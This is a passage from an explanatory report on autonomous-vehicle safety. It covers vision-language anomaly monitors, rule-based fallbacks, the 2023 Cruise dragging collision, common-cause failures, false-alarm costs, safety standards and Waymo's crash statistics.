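1. The model describes the image in four separate answers, covering the street, the infrastructure (such as signs and signals), movable objects, and the environment (such as weather and light).
2. The model receives the image again with all four descriptions. It looks for problems in each layer and between layers, then classifies the scene as normal or anomalous.

The test used 1,020 real driving images, half of them anomalous. Brusnicki and colleagues also used corrected output from the two-phase method to train a small model that produces its result in one query.

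| Method | Anomalies detected | False alarms on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| One simple question, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62% | about 16% |
| Two phases, five queries, same model | 90% | about 15% |
| Small model before training, one query | 48% | about 39% |
| Small model after training, one query | 91% | about 3% |

The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision, the share of alarms that were correct. Even a 3% rate is high for a real road, where anomalies are much rarer than in the test. If one image in a thousand were anomalous, the trained model would give about 34 false alarms for each correct one. At one image a second, it would give more than a hundred false alarms an hour, although many would come in clusters because successive images look alike. The training images also came from the same collection as the test images, so the model may do worse with other cameras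 or in other places.

Delay is another problem. A simple query to Gemini 2.0 Flash took 2.6 seconds on average, and the two-phase method needs at least two rounds of queries. If each round took as long, a car at 10 metres per second would travel about 50 metres before the result arrived. Small models can be faster. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) got a compressed model to answer in about half a second, but another compression method cut the share of anomalies detected to 10.6%.

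A strange scene does not always call for a different action, and a car can behave badly in an ordinary scene. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore ask a model what the car should do, without showing it the outcome, and compare the answer with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 77% of the inappropriate actions and raised false alarms on 12% of the appropriate ones. Judging the video in a single step caught only 54%, with 7% false alarms. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a monitor for vessels at sea, which often have more time to react than cars. The monitor checks for hazards up to once a second. It caught every hazard in a small test, with about 4% false alarms, but the hazards were synthetic.

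These monitors have an advantage over the exception handlers described earlier because nobody had to list "traffic lights on a lorry" in advance. But the model can assess only what the image shows. SAVANT uses images 360 pixels high. If they are 640 pixels wide and cover a 60-degree view, each pixel spans 3.6 centimetres at 20 metres, so a live cable two centimetres thick would be about half a pixel wide. Higher resolution brought little improvement in SAVANT's tests, but that average is weak evidence about hazards as thin as a cable.

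### Written checks on a learned driver

Developers can also let a learned planner drive and use written rules to check its output. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a rule-based fallback. The fallback checks whether the car can physically follow the planned path, whether the path obeys traffic rules, and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If the path fails, the fallback generates alternatives that keep a steady speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop, and picks the acceptable one closest to the original plan.

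| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

SafetyNet is known for reducing collisions by 95%. That figure comes from a simulation of recorded drives in which other road users could change speed but not direction. Coming within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the road edge counted as a collision. The remaining rate, about one collision every 217 miles, would be unacceptable on a real street. The car also drove passively more often, meaning it fell behind the human driver's recorded progress and drove much more slowly.

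Vitelli and colleagues then drove the system for more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control 7.9% of the time. The drive shows that the combination can handle real streets, but it was too short to confirm the simulated safety figures, because even at 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would have about an even chance of covering 150 miles without a collision.

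In simulation, the fallback did not prevent every failure. It set no minimum distance from lane boundaries and did not fully allow for errors in predicting other drivers. In one case, the learned planner had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance between the two vehicles. Increasing the training data from 5 to 300 hours improved the planner overall, but its collision rate fell only slowly.

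Robotaxi developers disagree about how much to rely on a single learned model. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models still hallucinate, or produce false output. According to Understanding AI, Wayve trains one model for the whole driving task and argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions.

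Waymo's own system is also largely learned. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that developers can train as a whole. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features, so its decisions can be checked during the drive. The separate layer that checks each proposed path is itself "AI-based", according to Waymo (2026), so it is not simply a set of written rules added to a neural network. Waymo published that description in August 2026, a few months before the incidents in closed freeway lanes.

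### Omissions that nobody wrote down

The test results fit the claim by Saisubramanian and her co-authors that learned models are incomplete too, since every learned planner failed in some kind of rare scenario. Unlike a written model, a learned model has no fixed list of obstacles and can respond sensibly to something new, but its failures are harder to predict.

Anyone who reads the fifteen candidate paths of PDM-Closed can see that it will never change lanes. By contrast, Vitelli and colleagues had to sort through failures by hand to find that their learned planner treated large vehicles as about the same size as others. Nobody had written that assumption down, so nobody could have questioned it beforehand or listed it among the conditions of a guarantee.

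One substitute is to detect that a scene is unfamiliar without identifying what is new about it. In *REDOUBT*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues measure how closely a scene resembles the planner's training data and separately estimate the risk that the planner's chosen path will cause a collision or leave the road. They treat a decision as safe only if the scene is familiar and the decision is certain. Both checks are necessary because a learned planner can be confident in a scene unlike anything in its training data, much as the belief update for the fallen tree produced an ordinary-looking mixture of car and truck. The method still depends on the inputs developers chose for the planner: the car's own state, other road users, static objects and a map. If perception misses an object, the rest of the scene may look familiar.

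Omissions in written models are also usually easier to repair. An engineer who wants PDM-Closed to change lanes can add paths into the next lane to its candidates. To correct the SafetyNet planner's mistake about large vehicles, developers would probably add more examples of buses and lorries and retrain it. They would have to repeat their earlier tests, because retraining can also change how the planner drives around ordinary cars.

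## Whether the safety layer has the same gaps as the planner

Developers can retrain a planner without changing its safety layer, but experts write that layer too. They choose the hazards its monitor checks for, the thresholds at which it reacts and the fallback it uses. The rival answers first disagree about whether these choices repeat the planner's gaps. The evidence is mixed and differs for the list of hazards, the fallback, the layer's independence from the planner, and the timing and drawbacks of its interventions.

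### A shorter list of hazards

The main argument for a safety layer is that many different causes lead to the same few kinds of accident. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that computes a zone around the vehicle and checks that the zone is free of obstacles, so nobody has to list the kinds of obstacle.

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) collects 27 reasons for a vehicle to stop, including sudden ice, a lost radio connection, roadworks and passengers who interfere with the car. The vehicle likewise responds to all of them with one type of manoeuvre, bringing itself to a stop that regulators call a *minimal risk condition*.

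Six of the 27 reasons come under the heading "unexpected, unconsidered by design". They include known hazards that turn out to be more severe than engineers assumed, and combinations of events that nobody imagined. These can trigger a stop only if they change something that the monitor measures, such as the distance to an obstacle.

Some harms involve no obstacle, or none that a monitor would count. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven publicly reported incidents with driverless vehicles. One entry, from a 2024 hearing, describes cars driving through emergency scenes and into downed wires, so a live cable on the road is a real hazard. In other incidents, the car endangered people who were nowhere near it by blocking an emergency vehicle on its way to them.

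A list of harms therefore also grows with experience, though probably more slowly than a list of scenarios. A fleet operator could test this by freezing the monitor's hazard list on a given date and sorting all later incidents into listed harms with new causes and harms missing from the list. If new causes keep appearing as mileage grows but unlisted harms stop appearing, the list of harms is more stable than the list of scenarios. Eleven incidents chosen because they made the news cannot show whether this is the case.

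### The Cruise collision

The proof for a safety layer requires a fallback that always keeps the system in its safe set. For a car, the fallback is usually to brake or pull over. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco pulled over while a woman was trapped underneath it.

The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. It was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The woman was about to enter that crosswalk against her signal. Times in the table are relative to the moment the taxi hit her.

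| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the taxi's lane while the taxi accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic makes her stop in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software orders it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
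| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over and drags her along |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

Most of these details come from a root-cause analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent and published with a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from both reports and adds a critique. Neither report is fully independent. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. Stanford CIS points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

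Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed the woman only if it had requested braking by the moment she landed in its lane. It concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman puts more weight on the earlier warning signs. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, its predictions for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The planner checked only whether either of them would cross the taxi's path.

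The dragging is more relevant to safety layers because it began in a subsystem meant to limit harm. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), this subsystem detected collisions and chose a response based on what the car had hit, where, and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

To locate the impact, the subsystem used the tracks of nearby objects from just before the collision. The woman was lying so low and close that the lidar sensors that produced those tracks detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The subsystem therefore recorded a side impact, which required the taxi to pull over. A frontal impact would have required an emergency stop.

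A second error then kept the taxi moving. It had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept it as the stopping place. A camera on the taxi's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified them. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

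The subsystem treated everything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so it did not matter that the software kept losing its classification of the woman. In Tempe, unstable classification had contributed to a death. Cruise avoided that problem by using a shorter list, which supports the argument for listing few, broad kinds of hazard. But the response still depended on which of four sides of the car had been hit, and those four options did not include the underside.

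Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help, and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. A wait of about five seconds would have given the staff a chance to keep the taxi still.

The gap remained after the accident, and Cruise kept its fleet running while it investigated, until California suspended the company's permit on 24 October. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators on 3 October, but its representatives did not point it out to the main regulators. They relied on a video to show it, and connection problems disrupted the video in several meetings.

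In November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said its update would have kept the taxi stationary. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven roughly 5 million miles by then. Even at the higher rate, a fleet would have only about a 40% chance of encountering the fault over that distance, so test driving on that scale would probably have missed it.

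### Whether there is always a safe action

The theory of safety layers gives little guidance on what the taxi should have done after the impact. A safe set contains only states in which no accident has happened, so the taxi had already left it. Choosing its next move was an ordinary planning problem, which required a model of what it had hit, where, and what surrounded it. Experts had written that model in advance, like the taxi's other models.

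The name "minimal risk condition" overstates how safe that condition is. Kröger and Brettin stress that it is only the least risky state available in the situation and may not be safe. To pull over, the car still needs its map and perception. Braking needs much less, but a car that simply brakes may stop in an unsafe place.

Tandon and colleagues list several such cases. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the traffic lanes in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and could not clear the road. In Austin in 2024, driverless cars pulled over and stopped in response to severe weather, as designed, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, also in Austin, a driverless car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until responders manually steered the car away.

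These cases show that stopping can do harm, but not that cars should stop less often. Tandon and colleagues drew the cases from news reports, public hearings and official documents, and did not count the crashes that stopping prevented. They recommend that cars learn to follow gestures and spoken instructions from people such as police officers, which would have helped in some of these incidents but not in North Beach, where the cars could not move.

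Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis could have encouraged Cruise to design its taxis to clear the road by themselves after a collision. The fix for one unsafe fallback, stopping in the road, may have contributed to another, moving after a collision.

Other robots may have no safe way to stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that an immediate stop can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone. A two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors falls over, and a robot that freezes while lifting a patient leaves the patient suspended in the air.

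In practice, it therefore matters how often the fallback is the best action available. Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal to judge fallback stops by how often they happen, how risky the stopping position is, and the rate at which vehicles leave it. Operators could record all three for every stop. They could also simulate alternative actions from the same starting point to find out whether any would have been better.

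### Failures that two layers share

Suppose a planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases and its monitor misses a dangerous situation equally often. If the two fail independently, they fail together once in a million cases. Multiplying the two rates is wrong if a single cause can make both fail, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

Let p be the probability that each layer fails, and β the share of those failures that are common to both. The probability that both fail in the same case is

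βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term counts shared failures, and the second counts separate failures that happen to coincide. The results for p = 1/1,000 are as follows.

| Share of failures common to both | Both layers fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 cases |
| 1% | 91,000 cases |
| 10% | 10,000 cases |
| 50% | 2,000 cases |
| 100% | 1,000 cases |

At 10%, the joint rate is about a hundred times what it would be if the failures were independent. Shared causes account for 99% of it, so removing every other failure from the monitor would hardly lower the rate.

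The Cruise collision had a shared cause of this kind. After the Nissan hit the woman, the software stopped tracking her steadily, so the planner had no reliable track to react to. The collision subsystem used the same poor tracks when it located the impact.

The check that ended the dragging used different information, the speeds of the taxi's wheels. The woman's body held back the taxi, and one rear wheel began to turn differently from the others. The check treated this as a loss of driving ability and triggered a stop. Without that stop, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The check was part of a system for detecting malfunctions and contained no model of pedestrians, so the lidar's blind area and the error in the map could not affect it.

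A monitor with its own sensors can still miss the planner's mistakes if both layers rely on the same assumption. Suppose the planner and the monitor have separate cameras, but both are designed on the assumption that the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, both allow 10 metres for stopping. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only half that deceleration, the car needs 20 metres, so the monitor can approve a plan that leaves too little room to stop.

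Difficult conditions can also make two layers fail together even if they share no parts or assumptions. In an invented example, one case in 100 happens in thick fog, where each layer fails 5% of the time. In clear weather, each fails about once in 2,000 cases, so each still fails about once in 1,000 cases overall. Even if the layers fail independently in any given weather, both fail about once in 40,000 cases, nearly always in fog. That is about 25 times the rate given by multiplying their overall failure rates.

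*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power, but it does not estimate how often this makes them fail together. Engineers can measure the overlap between the planner's and the monitor's failures in a particular system by running the monitor on cases in which the planner failed. If the monitor catches all of 300 such cases, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such cases in general.

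At one failure per 1,000 cases, collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 cases, and the result would still be consistent with one joint failure per 100,000 cases. The failures must also come from real operation, because if the engineers who designed the monitor invent the test faults, the test will leave out the same faults as the monitor.

### Late alarms and false alarms

A monitor that covers the right hazard can still be useless if its alarm comes too late, or harmful if it raises too many false alarms. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors together with the interventions they trigger, using two learned policies that control a robot arm from camera images and instructions. Of 1,562 runs on simulated tasks, 262 failed.

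During each run, they saved the state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. They then restarted from the saved states many times, either letting the policy continue or first running a fixed recovery script in which the arm pauses, puts down and releases anything it may be holding, and draws back. This produced 128,340 alternative endings. They called a state recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, an intervention from there had at least a 50% chance of success.

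The table shows the results for 66 failed runs of one policy, each of which lasted 220 steps.

| Available intervention | Failed runs with a recoverable state | Median step of the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 | 44 |
| Recovery script | 33 | 64 |
| Either | 34 | 64 |

Almost half of the failed runs could not be recovered from any saved point with these two interventions, so even a perfectly timed alarm would probably not have saved them. One monitor, which measured how long the arm had gone without moving noticeably, raised its alarm at step 133 on average in failed runs. By then, most of the runs that had been recoverable no longer were. But alarms at random times also tended to come too late, because the chance to recover often ended early.

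The recovery script sometimes did worse than letting the policy continue. Of 87 failed runs with a deliberately weakened version of the same policy, 51 had a state from which the policy could recover by continuing, but only 41 had one from which it could recover by running the script first. A fallback that helps one planner can therefore hurt another, even on similar tasks.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it pays to stop and reset the robot whenever the monitor raises an alarm. They measured costs in resets and priced time so that a typical successful run cost a tenth of a reset. For the monitor that alarmed at step 133, 1,000 runs work out as follows:

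- About 137 runs fail. The monitor detects 121 of them and saves 87 steps in each, on average. Each detection is worth 0.09 resets, or 11 resets in total.
- About 863 runs would succeed. A false alarm in one of them costs about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to start again on a task that it would have finished.

The monitor is therefore worth using only if it raises no more than about nine false alarms, or 1% of the successful runs. The researchers had set its threshold for a 5% rate, and on new runs the rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms. At that rate, the monitor added 78 resets to save 11. Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would have to keep its false-alarm rate to 2.0% to 3.3% in the two main tests to be worth using.

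Standard measures of a monitor's quality did not show this. Five measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no monitor clearly reduced losses in any of 15 comparisons with leaving the robot alone. A timer that stopped every unfinished run at step 168, using no sensors, lost far less than the monitor in the example. Running the recovery script after an alarm, instead of resetting, reduced the losses by a factor of 3 to 13, but still no monitor was clearly worthwhile in the main tests. One monitor did reduce losses with a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, because there were more failures to catch.

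The results come from a simulator, with one recovery script and invented values for the outcomes. Every failure was also a time-out, so failures wasted time but caused no damage or injuries. The conclusion about these monitors does not apply to cars, where one missed failure can kill someone. The same calculation can still be used there, since it needs only a value for each outcome and ordinary logs of failures, alarms and delays. The false-alarm rate should come from new data, because another monitor, also set for 5%, had a rate of 26.5% on new runs.

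### Safety demands that conflict

Two warnings can both be correct and call for opposite actions. Besides contradictions between the rules themselves, Jones and colleagues list several conflicts that arise only in particular situations. There may be too little time or space to satisfy every constraint, or satisfying one may make it impossible to satisfy another. A conflict can also arise or worsen because the system has too little information about its situation.

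During the storm in Austin, a car may have been unable to both stop driving and keep the ramp clear. This would have happened if it could not safely continue and had nowhere else to stop. A better monitor would not have changed that, but deciding earlier to leave the road might have.

Cruise's engineers had anticipated that clearing the road could conflict with staying still after a collision, and had written rules to resolve the conflict. Those rules would have kept the taxi still if it had recorded a frontal impact, but they failed because the software got the location of the impact wrong. The conflict resolver proposed for planetary rovers weighs the severity of each concern, so it would also choose badly if one of those severities were wrong.

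Operators could find out which problem is more common by logging every case in which two safety requirements conflicted and having reviewers decide later what the vehicle should have done. The ranking of requirements should be revised if the vehicle chose badly despite having correct information. If the ranking was sensible but the information was wrong, as in San Francisco, the remedy is better sensing or a rule for acting under uncertainty.

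### Who monitors the monitor

If a planner needs a monitor because experts cannot anticipate everything, the monitor seems to need its own monitor, since experts wrote it too. The second monitor would need a third, and so on without end.

In practice, the last safeguard is usually a person. The monitor that Aniculaesei and colleagues describe hands control to an operator in a remote centre. Kröger and Brettin cite a 2024 international standard under which a vehicle may resume driving after a fallback stop only with human involvement. The operator has to judge whether the cause of the stop has gone, perhaps from incomplete data, after a long period without incident, and while responsible for several vehicles. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely, but expect fewer as operators gain experience. Under German rules, the operator checks the manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes and the vehicle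 can reject those that the operator proposes, so neither decides in every case.

The regress is a sound objection to any claim that layers can guarantee safety in every scenario. Adding more layers does not protect against a cause that defeats them all. If each layer fails once in 1,000 cases, and a tenth of those failures come from one cause shared by every layer, ten layers still fail together about once in 10,000 cases.

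Defenders of safety layers can reply that a layer only has to reduce risk. In the same example, a single monitor reduces dangerous failures tenfold, from one in 1,000 cases to one in 10,000, although that rate is still a hundred times higher than it would be if the monitor and planner failed independently. The chain of monitors can also end with a component simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly, such as a comparison of wheel speeds, though nobody can prove that it covers every scenario.

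This reply is convincing only if the layer prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a planner alone would cause one serious crash every 100,000 kilometres, and the layer prevents nine out of ten of them. The layer also makes the car brake hard unnecessarily. If one in 10,000 of these stops leads to an equally serious crash from behind, the layer causes as many crashes as it prevents when it makes 9,000 unnecessary stops per 100,000 kilometres, or one every 11 kilometres. If such a stop is a hundred times more likely to cause a crash on a motorway, the limit there is one every 1,100 kilometres.

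Engineers can count unnecessary stops by running the layer on recorded drives. They need simulations or accident records to estimate how dangerous each stop would have been. In this example, a monitor that brakes without cause every 200 kilometres would be well worth having on the city streets but would make the motorway more dangerous.

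## Whether residual risk can be measured well enough to replace a guarantee

Engineers can judge a safety layer by comparing the crashes it prevents with those it causes, and they can judge a whole vehicle by counting harm in the same way. *Residual risk* is the risk of harm that remains after engineers have addressed every hazard they know about. Many standards bodies, regulators and operators hold that a guarantee for every scenario is unnecessary if this risk is low enough. People already accept some risk without a guarantee when they fly, take medicines and share the road with human drivers. But someone has to show that the risk is low, including the part that comes from scenarios nobody has listed.

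### Standards that allow for unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs when no part of a system is broken but its design or performance is inadequate for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An empty street on a dry day | A child steps out from behind a van |
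| Unknown | An odd object that the car happens to pass safely | A live cable on the road that no engineer has considered |

Engineers look for unknown scenarios by analysing the design, running tests and studying vehicles in use. When they find a hazardous one, they change the system or restrict where it operates. They must show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably small, but they do not have to eliminate every such scenario, so the standard is compatible with the UMass group's claim that some scenarios will always remain outside the model.

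Koopman helped write UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that first appeared in 2020. It requires a *safety case*. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A claim might be that a car fails to detect a pedestrian at most once in a million encounters. The evidence could be test results, and the argument would explain why those results apply to the streets where the car will drive.

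UL 4600 requires developers to address long lists of topics or show that they are irrelevant, and to have an independent assessment. It does not set a maximum acceptable risk or a required number of test miles. Developers must also keep checking their claims once the vehicles are in service. For example, if the car misses a pedestrian within its first 10,000 encounters, the claim above becomes doubtful, because if it were true, the chance of a miss that early would be only about 1%.

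### What the law requires

The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the system to be "free of unreasonable safety risks".

The UN rules of June 2026 also require a system to drive, in the words of the January draft, "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The law firm Sidley also finds no single bright-line metric in the draft (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

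Officials and industry are still working out what the wording means in practice. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes counting a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity justify it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that manufacturers explain their own way of comparing a system with a careful driver, with no method given priority. Two companies could then both claim to meet the standard using figures that nobody can compare.

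The UN forum passed identical rules under two treaties. The Korea Herald reports that under the older treaty, from 1958, manufacturers can sell a vehicle built in one member country in the others without further checks. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 treaty's version on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each country in that treaty still has to go through its own national process.

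Manufacturers in the United States currently certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. Safety cases may play a larger part there too. A paper that NHTSA (2026) submitted to the UN working group in October lists them among potential chapters.

### Miles without a death

None of these texts defines "unreasonable" as a number of deaths per mile. A natural minimum is to do no worse than human drivers, and *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λ is about 3/n, so after n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the fleet's rate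 is below 3/n. Setting 3/n equal to the human rate gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly that distance. However, at least one person has died in a crash involving one of them. *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit the motorcyclist and drove off. The result depends heavily on whether this death is counted.

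| Deaths counted | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.10 per 100 million miles |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.75 per 100 million miles |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.32 per 100 million miles |

The human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a like-for-like comparison has to include the motorcyclist.

The choice of human rate matters as much. The figure of 1.09 is a national average that includes motorways and country roads. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) excluded motorways and looked only at the four urban areas where Waymo operated. They counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against this rate, Waymo's mileage would be enough for a statistically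 significant result if one fatal crash counted, but not if two did. Waymo takes the cautious view that it has not yet driven far enough for such a result on deaths.

A test that allows no deaths would also reject many good fleets. A fleet twice as safe as the average American driver would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. Estimating a death rate close to that of human drivers to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

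More driving cannot always restore an assessor's confidence after a failure. In the simple calculation, a fleet that has a death just after reaching 275 million miles needs another 160 million without one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates how many correct classifications a car's monitor must make before a cautious assessor can be 95% confident in its accuracy. Under one of its four theorems, no amount of later success can restore that confidence after a single failure. The evidence a regulator should demand therefore depends partly on what the regulator assumes before seeing any data.

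### How often something new turns up

Crash counts do not reveal how many kinds of hazard are still missing from a model. An operator that logs unusual events can estimate this with a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next event will be of a type not yet on record is

P(new) ≈ N₁/N,

where N is the number of events in the log and N₁ is the number of types that appear in it exactly once. If many types have appeared only once, there are probably many more that the fleet has just missed. Suppose a log contains 10,000 exceptions, and 50 types appear once. The chance that the next exception is of a new type is then 50/10,000, or 0.5%. A fleet that logs 4,000 exceptions a week would meet about 20 new types in the following week.

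A team that lists hazards in a meeting cannot measure how many it has missed. The Good–Turing estimate partly solves this problem for operators, but only for events that the cars record. For example, a live cable lying flat on the road is not logged if it triggers no exception.

The estimate also depends on how analysts sort events into types. If they merge fallen trees, fallen branches and fallen poles into "fallen objects", fewer types appear only once and the estimate drops, although the street is no safer. The 0.5% is also a share of events, so it doesn't measure how much harm they do. The other 99.5% might mostly involve parked vans, while the new types include most of the fatal events.

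### When repairs stop paying

Operators usually reply that they repair each problem as it appears, so the risk keeps falling. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman objects that repairs work this way only if a few common surprises make up most of the risk. If much of it comes from a very large number of rare surprises, engineers can fix every problem they see and still make little progress.

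Suppose, with invented figures, that a new fleet meets 20 surprises per million miles. Half come from ten common types, each occurring once per million miles. The other half come from 100,000 rare types, each occurring once per 10 billion miles. Engineers fix each type after the fleet first meets it, and every fix works.

| Miles driven | Repairs so far | Unrepaired surprises per million miles |
|---|---|---|
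| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 million | 110 | 9.99 |
| 100 million | about 1,000 | 9.90 |
| 1 billion | about 9,500 | 9.05 |
| 7 billion | about 50,000 | 5.0 |

The rate halves over the first ten million miles, but halving it again takes another seven billion miles and about 50,000 repairs. An engineer who looked only at the first ten million miles would wrongly expect rapid progress to continue.

Repairs can even become harmful. Fixing one rare type of surprise prevents one occurrence per 10 billion miles. If more than one repair in 10,000 introduces a new type that occurs once per million miles, the repairs on average add more surprises than they remove. Waymo's trouble with school buses, for example, began with a software release that changed something else.

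The Good–Turing estimate can indicate such a tail, as long as the cars keep logging types that engineers have already repaired. After ten million miles, this fleet's log would contain about 200 events, and about 100 types would appear only once, so the estimate would be 50%, a hundred times higher than in the earlier example.

The objection is weaker if one repair can fix many kinds of rare surprise. Uber's repairs after the Tempe crash, for example, help with many kinds of object. If each repair in the numerical example covered 100 related rare types, the rate after 100 million miles would be about 3.7 instead of 9.9. Koopman's argument shows what would happen if the tail were heavy and repairs were narrow, but it does not establish that real fleets meet those conditions.

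### Crash records of driverless fleets

The crash records of driverless cars measure the combined effect of every hazard the cars meet, including those the experts did not list. Nearly all useful evidence concerns Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

Robotaxi and human crash rates are hard to compare, mainly because robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. To account for this, Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They thought this likely or possible in 22% of the cases. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own figures cover more miles and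 focus on injuries. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas and adjusts for where its cars drive most.

| Source | Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | A person would report it to the police | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Someone has a non-fatal injury | 81% | 68% to 89% |
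| Waymo | Someone has an injury | 82% | about 79% to 85% |
| Waymo | Someone has a serious or fatal injury | 95% | about 85% to 99% |

The intervals for Waymo are calculated from its figures, which imply about 183 injury crashes and three serious ones. The calculation treats the human rates as exact.

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often per mile than the average driver in the same places. The IIHS researchers reached that result independently and counted every doubtful case against Waymo. But the institute's president said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

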